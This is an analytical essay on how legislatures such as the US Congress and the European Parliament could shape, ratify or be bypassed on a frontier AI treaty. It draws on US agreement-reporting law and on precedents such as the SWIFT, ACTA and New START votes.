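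Parliament may still be right to vote yes. If the outcome without a treaty really is −40, a treaty at 80 leaves parliament 20 points better off. But if that outcome is actually 0 and the leader has exaggerated the danger, the same vote leaves parliament 20 points worse off, because 80 is 50 points from its ideal and 0 is only 30 points away. A parliament that wrongly thinks the danger is small will reject 80 and end up at −40, which also leaves it 20 points worse off. Parliament therefore needs its own estimate of the danger at least as much as it needs the treaty text.

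A fairly small chance of catastrophe is enough to produce these numbers. Suppose parliament thinks that without a treaty there is a 90 per cent chance of the ordinary outcome, 30 points from its ideal, and a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe 430 points away. The average distance is 27 plus 43, or 70 points, the distance from 30 to −40. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and anyone who agrees would surely place extinction more than 430 points away.

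This calculation assumes that the treaty removes the danger completely. If it only halves the risk, to 5 per cent, the remaining danger adds 21.5 points to the loss under any treaty, and parliament should refuse anything stricter than about 81. If the treaty barely reduces the risk, parliament's limit falls back almost to 60. Members who want influence over the terms should therefore ask how much safer this treaty would make the country, since agreeing that AI is dangerous does not settle how strict a treaty to accept.

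The example also assumes that a rejected treaty can't be renegotiated. If negotiators could return in a month with a better text, rejection would be much less frightening. Slovakia's parliament did not have that option in 2011, when it reversed its vote on the euro rescue fund within two days.

### What parliaments would still control

A frontier AI treaty would restrict private companies, which usually requires legislation. The MIRI draft would require each member to have an agency that deters banned research with penalties, and to pass any statutes this requires. It would also void clauses in employment contracts that stop staff from reporting violations. American practice suggests that Congress would have a substantial role in carrying out such a treaty. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens private chemical plants to inspection, Congress passed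 a statute in 1998 to apply it to American companies. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

Control over spending would give Congress a second source of influence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take chips from their owners if it paid compensation. At 2025 prices, the chips in a single data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. The draft would avoid most of this expense by letting owners keep their chips under supervision, but inspectors and secure facilities would still need funding. Members of the Executive Council would also pay for the international staff, so Congress could threaten to withhold the American share, while parliaments in other countries could not make such a threat.

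Existing statutes may reduce Congress's leverage. A president can already use export controls to stop companies from sharing some technologies with foreigners, and US agencies can order inventors to keep patent applications secret. Until 1996 the government used arms-export rules to restrict encryption software. A determined president might therefore carry out part of a treaty without asking Congress. It is uncertain how far these powers extend, particularly to a ban on publishing research. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a restriction violated free speech.

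Voters usually ignore treaties, which is one reason Moravcsik expected leaders to have so much freedom, but they are less likely to ignore a treaty on frontier AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Members of Congress are circulating several bills, some of them bipartisan, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

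Public concern gives legislators a reason to study a treaty, but it could also make them afraid to vote against one. Most of the public would support a president who came home with a promise to slow AI down, and few voters would follow an argument about who sits on the Executive Council. Public attention helps legislators most before the terms are final, when a popular demand can still change them.

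A written treaty would at least give members specific terms to argue about. The MIRI draft contains a number for almost everything, so a critic can say that 10²⁴ is too low or that twelve months' notice for withdrawal is too long. Nobody can do that with the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

### How the United States governs frontier AI without a treaty

In the United States, the president and a few companies made the main decisions about AI in 2026, so it would be misleading to compare a treaty with an ideal in which parliaments debate and amend every rule.

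On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. The order could hardly have imposed one, because, as Just Security explains, compulsory licensing would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

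Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls to do this, and the models returned on 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default (RANE, 2026, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*).

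By August the administration had reportedly finished a framework for testing new models, but it declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view of the June order, so the criticism extends beyond the left. Axios's *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules.

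In September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that he called it morally binding and that it created no new regulatory requirements.

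The accord provides some accountability, but to the wrong forum, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which owes the public no explanation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and the accord specifies no single testing method. The companies will therefore meet to agree on standards among themselves. In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to hire auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

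Congress voted on none of these decisions, although an earlier Congress had passed the export-control law. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but AP found no consensus on which proposals could become law, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry.

### Arms control or trade?

People who expect a treaty to weaken parliaments tend to have nuclear arms control in mind. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union followed nine years of intermittent talks and came with a classified agreement on the coordinates and layouts of weapons sites. Few people outside government knew enough to challenge the negotiators. The alternative to a deal was an arms race, which made any reasonable agreement look attractive.

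Trade talks are also secretive, but domestic opponents are better placed to challenge a deal. An industry that will lose from a tariff cut knows its own costs and can brief members of parliament. If the deal fails, the old tariffs usually stay in place, which most people can tolerate. This helps explain how the Walloons could delay the EU's agreement with Canada without seeming reckless.

A frontier AI treaty would resemble nuclear arms control more than trade in the ways that determine who settles the terms. The essential parties are two rival powers, neither will trust the other without intelligence and inspections, and many people regard failure as a threat to their survival. It would be more like a trade agreement in whom it regulates, because nuclear treaties mostly govern weapons that governments own, whereas an AI treaty would govern what companies may build. Those companies would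 have the knowledge and money to oppose it, and legislatures would have to pass laws to enforce it.

Some designs would make an AI treaty work more like a trade agreement. Villalobos and Maas would make access to other members' markets depend on meeting safety standards, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties on trade and finance have been more effective than most others. A country that stayed out would then face an ordinary commercial loss, which its parliament could weigh calmly. But this would do little to change talks between the United States and China, whose main reason to agree would still be fear of what the other might build.

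### Restoring public control or entrenching the executive

The best argument that a treaty would restore public control is that it would take decisions about superintelligence away from the few people who make them now. Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with the government, and that between one and ten people might control it. A treaty that stopped companies from building more powerful models for five years could also give legislatures such as Congress time to finish rules that they can't finish now. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, told AP that a pause would let Congress write better laws.

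Others fear that a government could abuse the power to approve AI models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if companies need White House approval to sell a model, an administration can demand concessions in return, including over what the model may say. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the June order against Anthropic was partly retaliation in a feud over military use of the company's models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project to build advanced AI, but lists concentration and abuse of power among the dangers of centralising development.

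A treaty would not have prevented the June order, and it could make such orders harder to challenge. A president who blocked a model could say that the treaty required it and that the evidence was secret. The MIRI draft would go much further by allowing a member, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb another country's data centres to prevent superintelligence. The member would have to explain its reasons publicly, and the Executive Council would have to review the action. The draft does not require any parliament to approve such an attack. National constitutions might, but a president would claim that the treaty had already authorised it.

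The strongest reason to expect entrenchment is that later legislatures could not easily change course. Congress can repeal a domestic ban on large training runs by passing another statute. To leave the MIRI agreement, the United States would have to give twelve months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and other members could still use force if it resumed dangerous work. These terms make sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as the draft assumes, but they would also bind voters for decades to a decision that one president and one Senate made.

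For the United States, a treaty would probably give Congress more say in the initial decisions but less freedom afterwards. Congress has so little influence over frontier AI now that even one vote on a public text, followed by legislation and annual budgets, would be an improvement. This depends on the president submitting the treaty for approval, and on Congress insisting on new legislation rather than letting existing statutes be used in its place.

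The European Parliament would lose more because it has already legislated. The EU's AI Act sets special duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The MIRI draft would ban training new models at a tenth of that size, under a council on which the EU had no seat. Limits that the Parliament could not amend would then override rules it had helped to write. The Parliament would lose less under the conditional treaty, since the EU could keep its own law and add audits and a power to pause development.

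## Can leaders avoid a ratification vote?

A US president can often make the same promise to a foreign government in any of four legal forms, and the form determines who at home has to consent. If 40 of the 100 senators oppose an agreement, it will fail as a treaty but could still pass in a form that needs only a majority. Choosing the form therefore gives a president some control over the size of the win-set.

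### Four legal forms

| Form | Who must consent | Binding under international law? | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote | Yes | Mutual defence, extradition |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority of the House and of the Senate, before or after the talks | Yes | Free trade agreements |
| Executive agreement based on an existing statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers | Nobody new | Yes | Settling claims, military bases |
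| Non-binding instrument | Nobody | No | The 2015 Iran nuclear deal |

Lawyers also count the second form as a kind of executive agreement, because it avoids the two-thirds vote. Scholars and policymakers generally accept it for trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). Opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued in court that it was void because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001, holding that the issue was a political question that judges could not decide. A senator who wants a two-thirds vote on a frontier AI treaty therefore can't count on a court to require one.

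The president's own constitutional powers cover much less. They include recognising foreign governments and settling claims against them, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. In 1953 an appeals court struck down an executive agreement on potato imports, partly for this reason. An agreement that limited which AI models American companies could train or sell would face the same objection.

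A president could get around the objection by pointing to a statute that Congress has already passed. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that the State Department bases its executive agreements on statutes more than on any other authority, and that some of these statutes do not expressly authorise any agreement. The export-control law that the administration used against Anthropic in June 2026 would be an obvious candidate. It might support a promise to keep certain models away from foreigners, but probably not a ban on training them in the United States.

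A president who can avoid Congress also loses a bargaining advantage. In the 1970s, US negotiators could tell the Panamanians that the canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. The warning would have had little effect if Panama had thought the president could sign the same terms alone.

### How often presidents use each form

Senate treaties have become rare. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, give these yearly averages:

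| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements signed | Treaties as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton (1993–2001) | 23 | 257 | 8% |
| George W. Bush (2001–2009) | 12 | 230 | 5% |
| Obama (2009–2017) | 5 | 148 | 3% |

The shares are approximate because the Senate does not approve every treaty it receives. Trump sent the Senate only five treaties in the first three and a half years of his first term, and Biden sent three in his first two years. Executive agreements have also become less common. The number of agreements in the State Department's published series, which includes both treaties and executive agreements, fell from 102 in 2016 to 62 in 2022.

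It is harder to say how many executive agreements Congress had authorised. For *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway sued the State Department for the memos in which it explains to Congress its legal authority for the agreements. They obtained 5,689 memos from January 1989 to January 2017. Most of the agreements lacked express authority from Congress. The three professors judged that in almost a fifth of the memos, the cited authority did not plausibly support the agreement.

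Nobody knows the total number of non-binding instruments, because until 2023 no law required the government to collect them. Bradley and colleagues assembled more than 3,000, partly through records requests to over 20 agencies. They concluded that most of the consequential agreements of the previous three administrations had been non-binding. The first official figures cover October 2023 to March 2025, when the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments to Congress, 88 of them non-binding (Hollis 2026, *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*).

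That makes 28 per cent, but the true share must be much higher because the figures leave out non-binding instruments made by the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, 2026) notes that the Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 such instruments in response to a lawsuit. These probably built up over many years, so the total is not directly comparable with 88 in eighteen months.

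### What presidents must report

Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. In 1969 a Senate subcommittee began to uncover military aid and base agreements that administrations had made without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 then required the secretary of state to send Congress every executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect. Presidents could still avoid reporting an agreement by making it non-binding, a gap that Congress partly closed in December 2022.

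The amended law, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* in the U.S. Code, requires the secretary of state to send the texts of new agreements every month, with the legal authority for each, to the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees. The secretary must also publish most of these agreements within 120 days. Secret agreements can go to Congress in a classified annex.

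A non-binding instrument falls under the law if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either committee writes to the secretary of state about it. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party, so the opposition can demand a text without winning a vote. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this power to ask for the arrangement under which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had deported. The State Department sent the diplomatic notes the following month.

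The law exempts non-binding instruments from reporting to Congress if the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency makes or carries them out under its own authority. A letter from a committee does not override this exemption. Binding agreements on the same subjects must be reported to Congress, although many are exempt from publication.

Compliance has been mediocre. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found in *International Commitments* (2026) that 90 of the 311 reports were late. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time. It gave the same one-sentence legal explanation for every non-binding instrument, citing the president's constitutional authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs. Hollis, who once worked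 in the department's treaty office, thinks reporting has worsened since the audit period ended.

The executive faces little penalty for reporting agreements late. Congress has twice cut off money for unreported agreements, in the late 1980s and from 2005 to 2007, but each time the money became available as soon as the State Department sent Congress the text. Nixon proposes to block funds automatically for any agreement reported late, unless Congress votes to release them.

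### Does the law cover the understanding on military AI?

The unwritten understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 is a difficult case for this law. How the law applies depends first on whether the two presidents meant to bind their countries. If they did, the understanding is an international agreement even though nobody wrote it down, and US law requires the government to put the substance of oral agreements in writing and send it to Congress.

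The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) sets out how State Department lawyers decide whether an undertaking is an international agreement. It must have at least two parties, all of them states or intergovernmental organisations, and they must intend to be legally bound. The undertaking must also be significant, as a promise between the two leading AI powers about the use of force clearly is. Its terms should be specific enough for someone to judge whether each side has kept its word.

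The understanding probably fails on the last two points. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no sign that the presidents thought they were creating legal duties. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much a human has to do. This vague wording supports the view that the promise was only political, though it is not conclusive, because intention is the key factor under the regulation.

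Even so, the regulation may require a written text. When "a question arises" whether an oral arrangement is binding, officials must write the arrangement down before the department's lawyers decide. The regulation doesn't specify who has to raise the question. A member of Congress could try to raise it, but nobody can sue over a breach of the regulation.

It is unclear whether the law covers unwritten, non-binding promises. Its duty to write down oral agreements mentions only international agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts may read such an omission as deliberate, and suggests that Congress could amend the law to settle the point. However, the regulation applies its test for non-binding instruments to "any undertaking", which could include a spoken one.

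The significance test would then be easy to meet, because the factors in the regulation include whether an instrument starts an important new policy with another country and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. But the regulation also exempts most documents that record the general outcome of a meeting between senior officials, if the government publishes them within 30 days. The White House could use this exemption by publishing a short summary before 19 December.

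The exemption for defence is the biggest obstacle. Bessent described limits on military operations, which only the armed forces could carry out. A committee might reply that the president made the promise as chief diplomat, without using any Defense Department power. But the exemption also applies when the armed forces implement an instrument under their own authority, so the administration would probably win.

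The administration can therefore probably keep the terms from Congress without breaking this law, although it would have had to report a binding promise on the same subject. If the law does apply, the report is due by the end of December, because the department must report each month's agreements during the following month. The senior Democrats on the two committees could write to the secretary of state now, before their party takes control of Congress in January.

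Congress may not see a promise even if it is written down. CBS News reported that the two countries agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If the memorandum is non-binding, it will probably fall under the defence exemption, and Congress will have no right to read it under the Case-Zablocki Act.

### Would limits on AI count as arms control?

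A separate statute limits the president's choice of form for arms control. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation*, the government may not take action under any act of Congress that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or with further legislation. A two-thirds Senate vote is therefore not always required. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles by a joint resolution of both houses. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) advised that Congress could even authorise the president to change an existing arms control treaty without another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

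Whether the statute would apply to AI depends on what an agreement limits, and on whether it obliges the country to do anything.

| Agreement | Does it oblige the United States? | Does it limit US armed forces or armaments? | Does the statute require Congress to approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | No | No | No |
| November 2026 understanding on military AI | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably not |
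| Binding ban on weapons that choose targets without a human | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Binding cap on training that includes the armed forces | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |
| Binding safety audits of commercial models only | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The cap on training is the most interesting case because it is central to the MIRI draft. A general-purpose model is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, though a model that writes advertisements might also select targets. Armed forces increasingly use AI for intelligence, planning and targeting. If AI determines who wins future wars, as many officials expect, a cap could limit American military power more than a cut in missiles would. A president who justified the cap as a way to stop an AI arms race would also find it awkward to argue that it had nothing to do with armaments.

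The statute has two loopholes. It restricts only action taken under an act of Congress, so a president might claim to be acting on constitutional powers alone. And a non-binding promise creates no legal obligation, even if the armed forces follow it exactly. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the country's short-range nuclear weapons by public announcement, without a treaty or a vote, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts. Presidents could restrict military AI in the same way.

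The US–China dialogue and incident channel fall well outside the statute. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as voluntary confidence-building measures, because they restrain neither country's AI programme and have no means of verification. It compares them with the US–Soviet measures of the Cold War. In its account of the September summit, the Chinese government also affirmed that AI must stay under human control, which echoes a 2024 US–China agreement on decisions to use nuclear weapons.

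### Britain and the European Union

The shift to non-binding instruments extends beyond the United States. Bradley and colleagues consulted experts and officials from more than a dozen countries, and many had seen the same change.

In Britain, a memorandum of understanding is normally non-binding, and drafters signal this by writing that the "participants will" do something, instead of the "parties shall" used in treaties. Titles matter less in American practice, and a document called a memorandum may be binding. Britain and the United States used a memorandum in April 2024 to agree that their AI safety institutes would work together on testing advanced models.

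A British minister gains less than an American president by avoiding a treaty, because parliament does not have to approve one. The minister avoids only a waiting period and the small risk of an objection, whereas the president no longer needs the support of 67 senators. But a British minister can keep a memorandum private more easily than a president can. Britain has no equivalent of the Case-Zablocki Act, so the opposition cannot compel the government to hand over a text just by writing a letter.

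In the EU, a non-binding arrangement avoids a vote in the European Parliament, whose right of consent applies only to binding agreements. It still needs approval from the national governments, which are represented in the Council. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland on its own, because deciding on such a commitment was the Council's job. The ruling did not give the Parliament a role in these decisions.

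The Parliament can still become involved if an arrangement requires new legislation. The EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States was a joint statement, so the Parliament held no consent vote, and Congress did not approve the deal in advance either. But the EU had promised to cut tariffs on American industrial goods, which required the Commission to propose a regulation that the Parliament could amend. A non-binding deal on AI might reach the Parliament in the same way if it required changes to the AI Act, but a deal that only set out how officials should use their existing powers would not.

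### Deals that the next president reversed

An agreement made without Congress is easier for the next president to undo. The Obama administration spent 20 months negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Because the deal was non-binding, Trump could abandon it in May 2018 without breaking a treaty. Biden tried to revive it but failed. In 2026 Trump went to war with Iran and then announced a new memorandum of about a page and a half, as Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs* recounts.

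The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement even more often. The agreement is formally binding, but each country sets its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. This helped Obama join in 2016 without asking the Senate. Trump's withdrawal took effect in November 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

Foreign governments notice this pattern and will offer less for a promise that may last only one presidency. If China thought there was an even chance that the next president would cancel an eight-year agreement after four years, the agreement's expected life would be six years. China would then have good reason to refuse concessions it could not reverse, such as dismantling data centres. It would have less reason to worry about an incident channel, which is useful as long as both sides answer it.

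A Senate vote might not have saved either agreement. The Senate approved the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, in 1992, and Trump has withdrawn from that too. However, *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a statistical study by the law professor Julian Nyarko, found that Senate treaties last longer than agreements that rest on the approval of both houses. This may be partly because presidents choose the treaty form for commitments that already have wide support and would have lasted anyway.

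Domestic legislation may protect an agreement better than the treaty vote. If Congress passed a statute banning large training runs to carry out a frontier AI treaty, the ban would still bind American companies after a president left the treaty, unless Congress changed the law or had written it to expire with the treaty. If a president had relied on executive orders instead, a successor could revoke them without Congress.

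### The case for avoiding a vote

Defenders of non-binding instruments argue that they are quick to conclude and easy to change. A government can usually leave one immediately, and a breach carries no legal penalty, so cautious rivals may agree to things they would refuse to put in a treaty. The argument is reasonable for AI, where a threshold based on computing power could be out of date within a year or two. It is also reasonable for small matters, because Congress has no time to vote on every arrangement for exchanging test results.

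The Senate's two-thirds rule gives presidents another excuse to avoid a ratification vote. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in 2015 that the administration had not made the Iran deal a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Kerry had reason to be frustrated, because in December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the 66 it needed. In the extreme case, 34 senators from the 17 least populous states, which have only about 7 per cent of the population, can block a treaty.

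But the two-thirds rule cannot explain why the administration avoided a vote on the Iran deal, because the deal did not have majority support either. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution rejecting it, two short of the 60 needed. A president who cannot get two-thirds of the Senate can instead seek a majority in both houses. The disability convention had enough Senate support to pass that way, even with the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Kerry's complaint is therefore a good argument for seeking majority approval from both houses, but a poor argument for bypassing Congress.

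Congress adopted a compromise for nuclear agreements with Iran in 2015. It can review an agreement before the president lifts sanctions, but the agreement goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses. A deal opposed by 60 per cent of each house would therefore survive, even though it would fail if the law required approval. A similar law for AI agreements would give members time to read the text and question officials, but a president with the support of just over a third of either house could still carry out the deal.

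## What can a parliament do with a yes-or-no vote?

When an agreement does need parliament's approval, members cannot redraft it, but they can often get concessions in return for their votes. Most of the concessions they can ask for affect only their own government. A few require foreign governments to agree again, which can cause the treaty to fail.

| What parliament does | What it means for the other governments |
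|---|---|
| Refuses consent | They must renegotiate, go ahead without the country, or give up |
| Delays the vote | They wait, and the text stays the same |
| Insists on a change to the text | They must agree to the change |
| Adds a reservation | They can object, and some treaties forbid reservations |
| Adds an interpretive statement | Nothing, unless they read the clause differently |
| Sets conditions for its own government, or obtains a promise from it | Usually nothing |
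| Withholds implementing laws or money | The treaty still binds the country, which may end up breaking it |

A reservation excludes or alters part of a treaty for the country that makes it. In a treaty between two countries, it amounts to a new offer, which takes effect only if the other country accepts it. In an interpretive statement, a country explains how it understands a clause without claiming to change it.

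The US Senate can attach any of these to its approval by a simple majority, before the final two-thirds vote. The European Parliament can only give or refuse consent, as it did in March 2026 with the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it has to obtain any concessions before it votes. In the 1990s it repeatedly threatened to reject a customs union with Turkey. According to *Parliamentary Involvement in European International Relations* (Thym, 2008), these threats won at least some symbolic improvements in human rights in Turkey.

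### When refusal is worth the risk

In the earlier numerical example, the leader negotiated a deal at 55, although foreign governments would have accepted 40. If parliament accepts 55, it ends up 25 points from its ideal of 30. Refusing leaves it 10 points away if the negotiators return with 40, and 30 points away if there is never a deal. If the probability of a new deal at 40 is *p*, the average distance after a refusal is 10*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which is less than 25 when *p* is above one quarter.

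Parliament should therefore refuse even if renegotiation is fairly unlikely, provided it can accept having no deal. But it has to estimate *p*, the probability of renegotiation, with little information, and a leader who likes the agreement will say that *p* is zero.

### The bank-data agreement

European governments told the European Parliament something similar in 2010, and it voted no anyway. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks, and US officials searched its records for terrorist financing. When SWIFT moved its European data to servers in Switzerland and the Netherlands, the United States needed an agreement to keep its access. EU governments approved a temporary one on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the Parliament a veto over such agreements. It took effect on 1 February 2010, and the Greens/EFA (2010), a group in the Parliament, complained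 that the Parliament had not yet voted.

Governments had come to regard the Parliament's approval as a formality (Ripoll Servent, *The role of the European Parliament in international negotiations after Lisbon*, 2014). Its members wanted Europeans to be able to challenge misuse of their data in American courts, and they wanted the United States to request specific records instead of receiving them in bulk. On 11 February they refused consent by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, which deprived the signed agreement of any legal effect (European Parliament, *EU/USA agreement*, official record, 2010).

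The United States wanted the data badly enough to negotiate again. In July the Parliament approved a second agreement by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions.

| | Agreement rejected in February | Agreement approved in July |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Nine months | At least five years |
| Transfers in bulk | Yes | Yes |
| Check on US requests | No role for Europol, the EU police agency | Europol must confirm that each request complies |
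| EU official in the United States with power to block searches | No | Yes |

The new text also excluded transfers between EU countries, as International Law Observer's *European Parliament approves SWIFT Agreement* (2010) pointed out. The Parliament had asked for this exclusion in 2009. According to Finextra's *MEPs nod through Swift data sharing deal*, members also obtained a promise that the EU would start work on its own system for searching the data, so that it would no longer have to send records in bulk.

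These gains were smaller in practice than on paper. EUobserver reported that Europol's data-protection supervisors found the first four American requests too general to judge whether the transfers were necessary, yet Europol had approved all four. US officials had given Europol staff extra information orally, which the supervisors could not check. In a later report, reproduced in Statewatch's *EU-USA COOPERATION*, the supervisors wrote that the situation on mass transfers "remains unchanged". The Commission dropped the plan for a European system in 2013. That October, after leaks about American surveillance, the Parliament voted 280 to 254 to ask for the agreement's suspension. The Commission declined, and the Parliament could not withdraw the consent it had already given.

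In *The role of the European Parliament in the conclusion of the Transatlantic Agreements*, Santos Vara concludes that the Parliament used its new powers more to assert its role than to change the agreements' content. It accepted most American demands once negotiators had listened to it. Ripoll Servent puts more weight on procedure, because the refusal gave the Parliament informal influence over later mandates and talks. Both judgements seem fair, since the refusal changed the text modestly and made it risky for negotiators to ignore the Parliament again.

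### Two refusals that ended the matter

In 2012 the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The agreement would have committed the EU and ten other governments to stricter enforcement of copyright and trademarks, including online. Large protests had followed its signature that January. The Commission had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the text was compatible with fundamental rights, but the Parliament chose to vote without waiting for the court's answer.

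Nobody renegotiated ACTA, which needed six ratifications to take effect and received only one, from Japan. Eleven parties had drafted it, so changing it to satisfy the European Parliament would have required the other ten to reopen their own compromises. Europe also lost little without it, since its existing laws against counterfeiting stayed in force.

The US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 had larger effects abroad. President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate two years earlier. Republican leaders scheduled a vote at short notice, knowing the treaty would fail. Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but the vote went ahead. The treaty lost by 48 votes to 51.

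The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it, so the Senate's refusal blocked it for everyone. Yet American conduct hardly changed, because Clinton promised to continue a moratorium on nuclear test explosions that dated from 1992, and his successors kept to it for more than two decades. Russia, which had ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. A country whose ratification is required can refuse a treaty and leave others to bear most of the consequences, which gives its parliament a much stronger veto than the parliament of a country whose ratification is not required.

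### Buying votes for New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The US Senate approved it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, after months of bargaining that did not change its text.

Republicans worried mainly about the condition of America's remaining nuclear weapons and about a sentence in New START's preamble on the relationship between missile defence and offensive weapons. To address the first concern, President Obama promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain the weapons. To address the second, the Senate added a statement that the preamble imposed no legal duty. The Russian parliament attached its own statement, which gave the preamble more weight. Neither government asked the other to withdraw its statement, and the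 treaty took effect in February 2011 with the disagreement unresolved.

Senator John McCain had proposed deleting the sentence instead, but the Senate rejected his proposal by 59 votes to 37. The deletion addressed the same worry as the statement, but it would have sent the treaty back to Moscow for Russia's agreement. Opponents who cannot defeat a treaty directly have a reason to propose such changes, since a simple majority is enough to adopt them.

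The Senate also required the president to seek talks with Russia on short-range nuclear weapons within a year, but it couldn't make Russia negotiate, and no agreement followed. The promised money wasn't guaranteed either, and Congress gave the weapons programme less for 2012 than Obama had requested. Jon Kyl, the senator who had bargained hardest for the money, voted against the treaty anyway.

### Procedures in which silence means consent

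The Senate and the European Parliament can stop an agreement by doing nothing, while under other procedures the agreement goes ahead unless members organise to stop it.

| Procedure | If parliament does nothing | What it takes to stop the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate treaty | No ratification | 34 of 100 senators |
| European Parliament consent | No agreement | Half of the votes cast |
| British treaty law | Ratification after 21 sitting days | A majority in the Commons, repeated for as long as the minister persists |
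| US review law for Iran | Sanctions relief goes ahead | Two-thirds of both houses, if the president vetoes |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House version | The export licence goes ahead | The same, within 30 days |

British governments usually control the Commons timetable, so members who want to object to a treaty first need ministers to give them a debate. In 2022 the Commons trade committee asked for a debate on a free trade agreement with Australia, but the 21 days for objecting ran out in July without one. That November George Eustice, who had been environment secretary during the talks, told the Commons that the agreement was "not actually a very good deal". Parliament still had to pass a law on government purchasing before the agreement could take effect, but by then it could not change the farm tariffs that Eustice had criticised.

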